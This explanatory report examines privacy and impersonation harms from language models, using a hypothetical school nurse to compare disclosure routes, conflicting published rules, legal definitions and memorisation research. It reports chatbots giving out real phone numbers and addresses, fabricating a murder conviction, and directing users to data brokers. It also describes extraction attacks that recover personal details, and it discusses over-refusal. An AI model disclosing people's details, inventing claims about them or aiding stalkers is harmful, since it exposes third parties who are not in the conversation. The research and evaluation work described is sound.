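# Privacy and impersonation harms from language models: why they are hard to specify and to evaluate

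## How a language model comes to disclose or imitate a real person

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, much of it copied from the web, and people use it to answer questions, summarise documents, draft letters and hold conversations. Much of the training text is about real people, so a model's output can affect someone who took no part in the exchange. It can affect their privacy by disclosing a fact about them, such as where they live, or impersonate them by producing words that readers will take for theirs.

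A language model discloses information about a real person and imitates one through the same mechanism. It works on tokens, which Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, define as characters, words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model until it estimates well which token is likely to come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats, with no separate check for truth. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, give the example of a model trained on the sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may rate "Leila owns a cat" as fairly likely, though that may well be false. A model asked where somebody lives may likewise give the real street or one that merely looks right, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

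### Four places a fact can come from

Mara Lind, a hypothetical school nurse, has her address in a public property record and moderates a local forum under a pseudonym. A model could reveal something about her in four ways.

A chatbot with no internet access may still be able to answer the question "What is Mara Lind's phone number?" If its training data included an old staff list with her number, the model may have stored that text closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Weidinger and colleagues recount that Lee Luda, a chatbot from the company ScatterLab, disclosed real people's names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. The disclosures led to a class-action lawsuit.

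An assistant that can search the web can disclose facts about a person whose name appears nowhere in its training data. If a user asks for Mara Lind's home address, for example, the assistant can open the property record and copy out the street. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) asked about a person's pet using ChatGPT's deep research feature, which searches the web at length for a single query. It found the name of the person's cat in a comment embedded in a web page's code. Even a cat's name can be sensitive, because websites ask for such details when a customer has lost a password.

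The third source is whatever the user has already supplied, in the current conversation or in a stored memory of earlier ones. A colleague pastes in an email thread where Mara mentions a hospital appointment. A week later the colleague asks for a note telling parents why the nurse's office will be closed on Thursday, and the draft mentions the hospital. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) describes an assistant connected to a calendar and email that answers "What should I do this morning?" by mentioning a sensitive medical appointment, even though its developers never trained it on the user's private data. The paper also notes that a shopping agent can pass a home address to an outside tool without the address appearing in its reply to the user.

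Finally, a model can disclose private information by inferring it. Suppose a man whom Mara has banned from the forum pastes in thirty of the moderator's posts and asks what the writer does for a living. Mara never mentions a job in them, but remarks about term dates and head lice may be enough. Weidinger and colleagues note that a model can get such an answer right purely from correlations in data about other people. Deleting every trace of Mara from the training data would therefore not prevent it. For this reason, they distinguish the remedies for inference from those for leaks of training data. Developers can address leaks with techniques such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record in the training data can change what a model is likely to output. To prevent inference, developers have to stop the model from drawing certain kinds of conclusion at all.

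In practice, the routes combine. Salha-Galvan and Xu give the example of a calendar entry, an old conversation and a recommendation that each seem harmless but together reveal that somebody is undergoing medical treatment. Research has covered these routes unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data. Another 43.6% dealt with the exposure of users' chat transcripts, for instance through a breach at the provider, where the model plays no direct part. The remaining 8% covered search, inference, and leakage from the context of a conversation.

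A fifth request asks for no fact about Mara: "Write a message from Mara Lind to the Year 4 parents, telling them to return the vaccination forms by Friday." Any competent model can write this from her name and job alone, and more convincingly with samples of her writing. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that someone could train a model further on a person's past messages in order to impersonate them. The message to the parents could be word for word the same whether the request came from Mara, the school secretary acting on her instructions, or a swindler who wants the parents to reply with their children's details.

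### Separate entries in the risk lists

In an early catalogue of language model risks, Weidinger and colleagues, a group based mainly at DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas and put disclosure and impersonation in different ones. They listed leaking private information and correctly inferring it under "Information Hazards", meaning harms that come from the spread of true information. They listed impersonation under "Malicious Uses", in an entry on fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. This separation makes sense because a model can leak an address without anyone intending harm, whereas a scam requires someone who intends to deceive.

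Later lists kept the division. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) has separate headings for "Information & Safety Harms" and "Malicious Use". In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built a database that by its 2026 edition held 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information is entry 2.1, under privacy and security. Impersonation is an example in entry 4.3, on fraud and manipulation, under malicious actors.

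The division is not clear-cut. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the inference of private facts, which is supposed to be a hazard even without a malicious user, with a hypothetical user who asks about a politician's personal life in order to bribe, blackmail, stalk or harass them. Impersonation is also hard to place. Slattery and colleagues give the example of impersonation "for illegitimate financial benefit", which is a poor fit for a forged message that makes Mara look foolish in front of the parents but earns nobody any money.

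Disclosure and impersonation are both hard to write rules for because whether harm occurs depends on facts about people that are usually not in the text. Brown and colleagues observe that publishing a private person's phone number may well be harmful, unlike publishing a company's. They draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which ties privacy to the norms of the setting where people share information, to argue that neither a human nor a computer can judge harm from the words of a conversation alone. Weidinger and colleagues make much the same point about impersonation. They note that a request for an email in the voice of a famous journalist may be for fun or for a scam, and that telling which may take detailed knowledge of the context.

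### What a clean rule would need

A specification is a rule that determines whether any given model output is a violation. Companies write such rules, and OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public collection of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A test case applies a specification to a particular prompt and setting, with a correct label and a method of scoring the model's response. For example, a user the assistant knows nothing about could request Mara's address from an assistant that can search the web. The test case would label disclosure a violation and score the response by checking whether her street appears in it.

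Such a test is only as good as its label, and labels are easiest to trust when the specification behind them is clean. A clean specification meets three conditions:

- A reader can apply it from the text alone.
- It gives the same answer whoever asks and whoever reads.
- Its answer does not change with time.

A rule against explaining how to make a given poison comes fairly close. A chemist can read a response and judge whether the instructions would work without knowing who requested them or why, and that judgment will still hold next year.

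A rule against revealing an address works much less well. "14 Mill Lane" looks the same whether it is Mara's home or a bakery. If it is her home, it is harmless for her sister to have the address but alarming for the man she banned to have it. It also stops being her address when she moves.

It is no easier to tell when writing in someone's name is harmful. The note about vaccination forms doesn't show whether Mara approved it, and it misleads only parents who think that she, rather than the secretary, wrote it. Any permission she gave may also lapse when she leaves the job.

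In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) bars detailed recipes for dangerous substances, such as methamphetamine, "regardless of context". But it says that what personal information counts as private or sensitive "depends in part on context". For example, the model should give out a public official's office number but not the personal one.

The boundary of the recipe rule is also unclear. The rule allows a general overview but not precise quantities, so somebody has to decide where an overview ends. OpenAI also accepts that some knowledge will get through under a different framing, as when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Still, these disputes are about how much detail a text contains, and they can be settled by reading the text.

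Mara's home address is harder to classify under the rules now in use. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, tests models against twelve categories of hazard. Its privacy category allows a response to contain publicly available information about an individual, but not sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's security, and its first example of such information is a home address. Because Mara's address is publicly available, an annotator could mark its disclosure acceptable under the rule on public information or unacceptable under the home address example. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that screens what models produce, has a one-line privacy definition covering "sensitive, nonpublic personal information", so it would seem to allow the address.

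OpenAI, by contrast, requires its model to refuse requests for private information "even if the information is available somewhere online", and its examples of violations include a response that tries to find employees' homes through a city's property map. The model would therefore have to refuse in Mara's case, and on a strict reading it would also have to refuse a neighbour who needs to post her a letter about a shared fence. The three published rules thus each lead to a different treatment of the same entry in a property register.

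Often no rule covers impersonation, and neither *AILuminate* nor Llama Guard has a category for it. A forged message from Mara could count as fraud, which *AILuminate* places under nonviolent crimes, or as defamation if it is verifiably false and likely to injure her reputation. The forged note about vaccination forms fits neither category, at least until somebody uses the replies.

Part of the explanation is what rule-writers choose to describe. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined the category definitions in 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks. Of the 144 definitions they could classify, 104 described only properties of the model's output, 25 described the user's intent, and 15 described the user's condition or the effect on the user. They were concerned with children who tell a chatbot about abuse at home,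 but the count is also relevant to Mara's case. A reader can try to apply an output-only definition from the text alone, but only because it leaves out who Mara is, who is asking and what she agreed to. A definition based on intent takes some account of who is asking, but someone then has to infer a stranger's intent from a single typed line.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Precision and recall, which recur throughout this field, measure how well a system applies a rule. Suppose a detector reads 100 responses, of which 10 are violations. It flags 12, and 8 of those 12 are violations. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of violations the detector caught, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The 4 harmless responses it flagged are false positives. If every flag leads to a refusal, each of them is also an over-refusal, meaning that the system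 declined something harmless.

Precision depends heavily on how rare violations are. If the same detector is run on 1,000 responses that again contain 10 violations, and it still flags 4 in every 90 harmless responses, it produces 44 false positives alongside its 8 correct flags. Precision falls to about 15%. Egal and Taskin raise this problem for children's disclosures, where a classifier sensitive enough to catch real abuse would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints about parents. A detector for harmful questions about named people would have the same problem if most questions about named people are innocent.

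All of these figures also depend on the labels being correct. Suppose one of the 8 correct flags in the first batch was a response giving Mara's address, and a second annotator relabels it as harmless based on the words "publicly available". The batch now holds 9 violations, of which the detector caught 7. Precision drops from 67% to 58%, recall drops from 80% to 78%, and false positives rise from 4 to 5, although the detector has not changed.

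## What counts as private information about a person

Published rules disagree about Mara's address partly because people use "private information" in at least three senses. An engineer building a filter usually means a list of data types, such as addresses and phone numbers, called personally identifying information (PII). In everyday speech, the phrase means something secret, or at least not public. Lawyers in the European Union use a broader term, personal data, for any information relating to an identifiable person.

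The three definitions disagree about quite ordinary examples:

| Example | On a typical PII list? | Secret? | Personal data in EU law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's address, in a public property record | Yes | No | Yes |
| A home number once printed in a phone book | Yes | No | Yes |
| A senator's office number | Yes | No | Probably |
| Mara's mobile number, which her friends have | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
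| A friend's divorce, confided to two people | No | Mostly | Yes |

Most people would want a chatbot to give out the senator's office number and to withhold Mara's mobile number and the news of the divorce. Of the three definitions, only secrecy sorts those cases correctly, but it would also let the chatbot tell anyone where Mara lives.

### Lists of data types

A list is attractive because a computer can apply it from the text alone. Phone numbers and email addresses follow recognisable formats, so a program can find and remove them from millions of documents. Under a well-known list in American health privacy rules, a hospital may treat patient records as de-identified after removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. The hospital must also know of no way to identify patients from what remains, a condition that no program can check by format.

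The format of a phone number doesn't reveal whose it is or what it is for. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Gizmodo journalist Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his own number. He gives one number out freely and compares it to an inbox for spam, so even for a single person, the type of data doesn't determine whether it is private. The chatbot Perplexity refused to provide a phone number but readily gave his username on Signal, a messaging app. A stranger can use either to contact him, but a filter for phone numbers would miss the username.

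Lists also miss most of what people would call private. Developers sometimes try to remove private information from training text, which they call sanitisation. Brown and colleagues argue that this catches only "a vanishingly small portion" of the private information in text, because most of it appears in ordinary prose. In one of their examples, Alice tells Bob something private and his reply repeats it, so the information remains even if all of Alice's messages are deleted. If Bob has also passed it on in another conversation, where Alice never appears, deleting the whole first conversation doesn't remove it either.

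In Mara's case, too, a PII filter would catch "14 Mill Lane" but miss "the nurse at the primary school is off on Thursday for her scan", a disclosure many people would mind more.

Adding topics such as health, religion and divorce to the list would catch the sentence about the scan, but it would also catch a news report that a senator has announced a cancer diagnosis. Each new topic raises recall and lowers precision, and a long enough list would cover nearly everything people say about one another.

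### Secrecy, and secrets with several owners

Most information about people falls somewhere between a secret that one person keeps and a fact that everyone can look up. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum from Wikipedia, which is fully public, to someone's search history, which is fully private. Defining private as secret works for the two phone numbers, because the senator's office publishes its number and Mara doesn't publish hers, but it is harder to apply to information between those extremes.

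They also drew up a table of private information that records how many people own each item and how many know it. They call the people who know it the in-group. Six of their examples are:

| Information | Owners | In-group |
|---|---|---|
| A personal password file | 1 | 1 |
| Bob's texts to a mental health crisis line | 1 | 2 |
| A wife's social security number, which an employee sends to his company to arrange insurance | 1 | 3 |
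| Alice's divorce, which she tells two friends about | 1–2 | More than 1 |
| The Panama Papers, before publication | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| A software developer's name, address and phone number, posted as contact details on the code-sharing site GitHub | 1 | Unlimited |

Only the password file fits the simple idea of a secret. The crisis counsellor may pass on what Bob wrote, but only if Bob is a danger to himself or others. The employee sent someone else's social security number. Three hundred reporters discussed the Panama Papers for a year before releasing them, so information can be shared within a very large group and still not be public. The GitHub details are visible to everyone, but people posted them so that others could get in touch about software.

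An annotator applying a secrecy rule to these cases would need to know who belongs to the in-group and what they may do with the information, but the text rarely contains either. If Mara tells two colleagues about her scan, one of them can reasonably ask an assistant to draft a message to the other about covering Mara's shift. Whether the assistant should mention the scan depends on whether the second colleague already knows about it.

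Shared ownership also makes permission difficult. Suppose Mara's sister tests positive for an inherited condition and wants help writing a public post about it. The result is hers to share, but it also raises the odds that Mara has the condition. Mara hasn't agreed to the post, and a secrecy rule doesn't determine whose wishes count. Brown and colleagues raise a related problem with consent to training, which is that a person's private information is likely to appear in text that many other people wrote, so no individual can decide what happens to all of it.

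Worse, under a secrecy rule, private information loses its protection once someone exposes it. If the man Mara banned posts her mobile number on a website, the number is now public, and the rule would let a chatbot repeat it to anyone. Brown and colleagues point out that people sometimes publish text specifically to violate someone's privacy, and that text can be publicly available without being intended for the public.

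Rule-writers often try to handle the remaining cases with an exception for public figures. The exception works better when it covers particular topics rather than everything about a person. A senator's votes and office number are fair subjects, but the school that the senator's children attend generally isn't. If a local newspaper covered Mara's vaccination campaign, she could become a minor public figure. A chatbot could then discuss the campaign, but the coverage would give nobody a new reason to know where she lives. Some topics stay contested, such as an illness that might affect a senator's ability to serve, and whether a topic is fair to discuss can change when the senator retires.

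### Personal data in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data in Article 4(1) as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whether or not the information is secret. A person can be identifiable directly or indirectly, for example through a name, location data, an online identifier or details of their economic or social identity. *What is personal data?*, published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, calls the concept broad and gives names, addresses and health records as examples.

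The definition makes no exception for information that is already public. It covers Mara's address, mobile number and scan, and also her posts as a moderator if somebody could identify her from them. This fixes the main weakness of a PII list, which is that it misses private facts in ordinary prose.

The European legal definition of personal data can't serve as a specification by itself, though. "Mara Lind is a school nurse" is personal data, and so is a senator's voting record. If every disclosure of personal data were a violation, a model couldn't name the winner of an election. European law avoids this problem because the definition only determines whether the law applies. Other articles determine whether a particular use is lawful, and they require a legal ground such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own interests. A test writer who borrows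 only the definition can identify which outputs need judging, but still needs a criterion for deciding which of them are violations.

The EU has recently come close to narrowing the definition. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under one amendment, data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. A company that stored Mara's forum posts under her pseudonym might then have been free to treat them as non-personal data, even though the banned man could perhaps work out who wrote them.

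The EU's data protection authorities objected, and member state governments dropped the change from the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), their text would keep the current definition but clarify when someone counts as identifiable. The European Parliament still had to agree on its own position before negotiations on the final law could start.

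The governments were more willing to change what companies may do with personal data. Their text contains a new article on AI, which noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, calls a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in *AI* (2026). noyb, which campaigns against the package, argues that the article would automatically give companies a legitimate interest in using personal data to train or run AI products. White describes the AI provisions more mildly, as clarifications of the lawful grounds combined with a need for safeguards. On either reading, information about Mara would remain personal data but the rules for using it would change, so a test label based on European law would need a date.

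### Does repeating a public fact do any harm?

Suppose the property register is open to everyone and a user asks a chatbot for Mara's address. On one view, answering does her no harm, because anyone can already get the address. Registers are public for good reasons, such as letting a buyer check that the seller owns the house. A refusal would frustrate the neighbour with the shared fence and barely slow anyone who can use a search engine.

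Phone books are some evidence for this view. Novak recalls that every American city used to distribute one listing nearly all residents' numbers and addresses, and that people considered this extremely normal.

The usual reply is that public facts used to be hard to find, which protected people. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an essay for the American privacy organisation EPIC, compares a paper record in a filing cabinet with the same record in the hands of a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people. Someone who wanted the paper record had to know roughly where the person lived, visit a government building, complete the paperwork and perhaps wait. Buying the person's address from a broker takes only a name, perhaps an approximate age, and a few dollars. Sherman reports that abusive people have used brokers for decades to find, stalk and even murder their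 victims, most of them women, and that people planning political violence now use brokers to find public servants.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court let the government withhold a compiled criminal record from journalists even though the separate entries were public in courthouses and police stations. The court thought the person had an interest in the scattered originals remaining hard to find, which it called "practical obscurity".

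The effort needed to find a fact protects people partly by deterring those who would misuse it on impulse. A neighbour with a fence to repair will go to the records office, whereas a man who is furious for one evening may not. Effort does much less to stop somebody determined. The protection may also be gone already. If a broker sells Mara's address online, a chatbot that repeats it saves the user a few dollars and a few minutes. Sherman accepts that a violent person could find the brokers through a search engine and blames the brokers for selling the data. The disagreement depends largely on how hard the fact was to find before the chatbot answered, so a test case would have to record that difficulty as well as the fact.

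The phone book is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because people could ask for an unlisted number, each book covered a limited area, and nothing in it linked a resident to an employer or to opinions on a forum. Novak concludes that culture has shifted and that a phone number is now "a closely guarded secret", and he doesn't use the phone book to dismiss today's worries. If he is right, annotators in 1990 and 2026 should label the same disclosure differently.

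In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The article covered ongoing work by doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators on how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

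Novak ran his test in response to Guo's article. ChatGPT gave him an old home address and a phone number he had used for many years. Both appeared to come from a PDF of a request for government records he had made in 2016. The document was public, but hardly anyone would have come across it by accident, and ChatGPT gave out the details in answer to a simple question. The other four chatbots, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok, refused to give his phone number. Grok refused even though the technology outlet Futurism had found it giving out private individuals' home addresses five months earlier. One journalist asking about himself is a very small sample, but it showed that major products were treating the same request differently.

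A chatbot can also make personal information easier to find without disclosing any itself. Sherman asked several chatbots for "someone's home address", and Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused. These refusals are weak evidence, since the question named nobody and there was no address to give. But when Sherman asked where else to find a home address, both Gemini and ChatGPT listed kinds of public record and mentioned people-search services. Gemini named particular companies immediately, and ChatGPT named ten when asked.

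Those answers contain no information about a particular person, so they would not count as disclosures under any of the three definitions. They could still help the banned man find Mara. A rule that covers only private information would not apply to these answers, and a rule that covers help with finding people would also apply to advice for someone looking for a lost relative.

### Wrong numbers, old addresses and invented crimes

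The facts disclosed in the examples so far are true, or once were. Chatbots also give out false information about people, and it is unclear whether that is a privacy issue.

Wrong phone numbers are the most common complaint in the 2026 reports. Novak mentions a software developer in Israel, also in Guo's article, who began receiving customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, describes a Spanish man whose number Gemini and ChatGPT gave by mistake to customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies. He received at least eight calls or messages from them between August and October. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) identifies him as an engineer with no connection to the businesses.

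Nobody in the Spanish case asked about the engineer, but the answers gave his phone number as a pharmacy's or a clinic's. Strangers then contacted him on a number he had never given them, which is a harm privacy rules are supposed to prevent. A test that looks for a person's name next to their number would miss this, and a filter can't solve the problem by blocking phone numbers, because customers need businesses' real numbers.

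A model can give out a real person's phone number without having stored it. Suppose a country has 100 million possible mobile numbers and 60 million of them are in use. A number made up at random has a 60% chance of reaching somebody's phone. But random numbers would spread the calls across many people. Two companies' products repeatedly led people to call the same man, which suggests that both relied on the same mistaken text, or that something about his number made it a likely guess.

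Out-of-date information can move the harm from one person to another. Novak was relieved that his address and number were old. If Mara moved last year and a chatbot gives the banned man her previous address, she is safer than if the address were current, but the new tenant may find him at the door. A scoring method that checks for Mara's current street would count that answer as a pass. ChatGPT made a similar error when Novak asked for another number in California. Its answer was false about the journalist, but it disclosed the real number of a different Matt Novak.

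An entirely invented story can do more damage than either. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. It also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the false claim more believable. noyb based its complaint on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. That requirement would make little sense if only true statements counted as personal data, so a false statement about an identifiable person is also personal data under European law.

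Privacy, accuracy and defamation are nonetheless different complaints, and Mara could have any of them:

- "Mara Lind lives at 14 Mill Lane", if true, may violate her privacy. The statement is accurate and does nothing to her reputation.
- The same sentence is inaccurate if she has moved, but it still isn't defamatory, because nobody thinks less of a person for living on Mill Lane.
- "Mara Lind lost her last job for stealing medicines", if invented, is both inaccurate and defamatory, since defamation is broadly a false statement that damages someone's reputation.
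- If the story about the medicines is true, most legal systems won't treat it as defamation. It may still be private, especially if it happened long ago.

The remedies can conflict. A developer can make a model more accurate by having it search the web before it answers questions about people. This would help Holmen, because a search would turn up no such crime, but it would hurt Mara by replacing a plausible guess at her address with the right one.

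Counting only true claims as privacy violations creates two problems. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that Mara is being treated for alcoholism. The parent can't check the claim, and may treat her the same way whether or not the model made it up. An evaluator would also have to obtain her medical history to score the response. A rule against making any claim about a private person's health avoids both problems, but a model following it would also have to decline when Mara's sister wants help writing a get-well card that mentions her scan.

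### The rules developers write

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance for their models that bears on Mara's address. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with high-level commitments, including one to safeguard individuals' privacy "in their interactions with AI". Read literally, this protects the conversation of a stranger who asks an AI where Mara lives, but it doesn't protect Mara, because she isn't the one interacting with the AI. Her protection comes from the more specific rule against giving out private information even when it is available online.

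That rule also has to bind users. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, developers and users. The person being discussed is not in the ranking. Many of the Model Spec's other rules, such as those on tone, are defaults that a user can change. A privacy rule that users could change would not protect Mara, because the user may be the person she needs protection from.

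Refusing everyone is crude, but OpenAI writes some rules in advance instead of leaving the model to work out each case because the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current conversation. It rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer. To help Mara's sister and refuse the banned man, the assistant would need to know those facts, but either of them could type "I'm her sister".

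OpenAI treats false information differently. The Model Spec lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an execution error, in the same category as a wrong medication dose. It suggests avoiding factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty, rather than refusing. ChatGPT did express uncertainty in Novak's test, when it warned that it couldn't verify whether his old number was still active, but the warning would not have helped whoever has the number now.

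The test also showed that ChatGPT doesn't always follow the rule. In May 2026, seven months after OpenAI published that edition, ChatGPT gave out a home address that it had apparently found in an online document. OpenAI acknowledges in general that its models don't always follow the Model Spec, which it describes as partly a target for future behaviour. It published a newer edition on 18 August 2026, but the summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention privacy.

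When OpenAI announced an earlier revision, it wrote that the model should never provide detailed instructions for "violating personal privacy", and listed this alongside building a bomb. Such instructions could include the steps for finding someone's address, but those steps also have innocent uses, such as tracing an heir. It is unclear whether the list of record types that ChatGPT gave Sherman is detailed enough to break the rule.

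Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude lists individual privacy among many values the model should weigh against one another, and does not include it in the short list of things Claude must never do. In Mara's case, the model could in principle distinguish the neighbour's letter about the fence from a bare request for her street. This approach would also make the correct label harder to write down, because two careful annotators could weigh the same values differently.

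In Novak's test, however, Claude behaved much as a fixed rule would require. It refused to give his number and said that sharing private contact details raises privacy concerns even for journalists. Novak then claimed that Matt Novak had once given him the number and that he had forgotten it. Claude still refused, which would be right if a stranger had made up the story but wrong if a friend had really forgotten the number.

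## Personal data memorised from training text

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and nobody can find Mara's phone number by looking at them. Researchers therefore test what the model does. They try to get it to reproduce a piece of its training text (extraction), or only to tell whether a particular text was in the training data (membership inference). Developers can also use differential privacy to put a mathematically proven limit on such leaks in advance. These methods provide the field's most exact definitions of leakage, but they miss much of what Mara would care about.

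### Getting training text back out

In the standard extraction test, researchers give the model the start of a training passage, called a prefix, and check whether the model continues with the original words. If it does, they call the passage extractable. In Mara's case, a tester could supply the lines above her entry in an old staff list and see whether the model produces her number next.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ran extraction attacks on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Brown and colleagues report that the attack recovered a person's full name, address and phone number, and that larger versions of GPT-2 had memorised more. Their table of private information includes a software developer's contact details from GitHub, which were also extracted from a language model this way. Early attacks recovered hundreds of passages word for word, according to *Characterizing Memorization in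 Diffusion Language Models* (2026), and later work found that memorisation rises with model size and with how often a text appears in the training data.

Reproducing a training passage doesn't prove that the model memorised it, because some text is easy to predict or to elicit with a prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) repeated a published method that seemed to extract a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from the model Llama 2. The same method also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Llama 2's training had ended.

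Their remedy is a matched comparison, which runs the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model had to produce the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so predictability alone would account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for unseen ones, and the only success among the unseen passages turned out to be text that was in the training data.

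Personal details are short, which makes it hard for privacy researchers to tell whether a model memorised one or guessed it. A phone number, for example, may take fewer than ten tokens. But length is only a rough guide to how easy a detail is to guess, which is the more important property. If a model completes "Mara Lind, school nurse, tel." with ten correct digits, luck is a very poor explanation, since ten random digits have ten billion possible values. If it completes her email address as her first name, a dot, her surname and the school's domain, it may only have guessed, as anyone who had seen a colleague's address could.

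Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how often models guess personal data from clues in the prompt. They took email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from a public training corpus and gave three models the hundred tokens that came before each one. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. On average, the prompt already contained about 90% of the email address when the model got it right, and 50% when it failed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. Excluding prompts that contained half or more of the answer reduced recovery almost to zero.

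Luo and colleagues also gave the models only a name and asked for the matching email address. The models very rarely succeeded, and about 80% of the addresses they got right were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name in the usual way. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated memorisation. That seems right for the models they tested, which are fairly small and old by 2026 standards and had no further training on private documents.

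For Mara, however, a correct guess is as harmful as a memorised answer. If the banned man asks for her email address and the model works it out from her name, he can write to her. The controls that Luo and colleagues recommend therefore suit a test of memorisation but not one of disclosure, because they exclude answers that are correct and harmful but easy to guess.

Models also produce real people's details when the prompt names nobody. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-J-6B, an older open model, responded 5,000 times to a prompt with no name in it. Its responses contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails, a large archive of one company's correspondence that was in its training data. The researchers counted only addresses found in the archive, because a model asked to finish "please send an email to" nearly always writes something that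 looks like an address. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test and called the leakage negligible, with a hit rate of about 0.3%, though their largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. Nobody could use such a prompt to look up Mara, and some of the matches may be coincidences. But even a low rate can expose many people when a model gives a very large number of responses.

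How many times the tester asks also matters. Chatbots usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model gives Mara's number once in every thousand attempts, on average. A tester who asks ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and one who asks 3,000 times has about a 95% chance.

For this reason, Cooper and colleagues define extractable memorisation by two conditions. The model must be more likely to produce the text than a matched comparison would explain, and it must be nearly certain to produce the text within a stated number of attempts. Text can meet the first condition but not the second. By their comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some passages that count as memorised are so improbable that producing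 one would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised Mara's number, because a different prompt or more attempts might still produce it. The tester can report only that a particular procedure didn't produce it within a set number of attempts.

### Telling whether a text was in the training data

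Membership inference has a more limited aim than extraction, because the tester already has the text, say the staff list, and only wants to know whether the model trained on it. Models tend to assign higher probability to their training text than to other text. Most methods therefore calculate the probability the model assigns to the text and guess that it was in the training data if that probability is above some threshold.

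Membership in the training data can itself be private. Brown and colleagues point out that if a hospital trains a model on patients with one disease, anyone who knows that Mara's record was in the data knows her diagnosis. Membership reveals far less when a model was trained on much of the web. Learning that the training data included the staff list doesn't give the banned man Mara's number, and if he has the list, he already has the number. For such a model, testing for membership is more useful to Mara, who may want to know whether a company used her data, and to researchers who want to estimate how much the model has memorised.

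Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, doesn't work very well on large models. Researchers usually report AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random outside text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) compares several earlier studies and puts the AUC at about 0.5 in one from 2024 and below 0.7 in one from 2025. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on passages containing email addresses and got scores between 0.5 and 0.6.

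Higher scores can be misleading. If all the training texts date from before 2023 and all the outside texts from after it, a method can score well by picking up on dates and topics, without detecting any memorisation. Baidoo and Diboo found that many studies assembled their texts after the fact in ways that allow this. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using models whose developers published the training data along with copies of the model saved partway through training. The text a saved copy had already been trained on and the text used later in training are from the same source, so a method that separates them can't be relying on dates.

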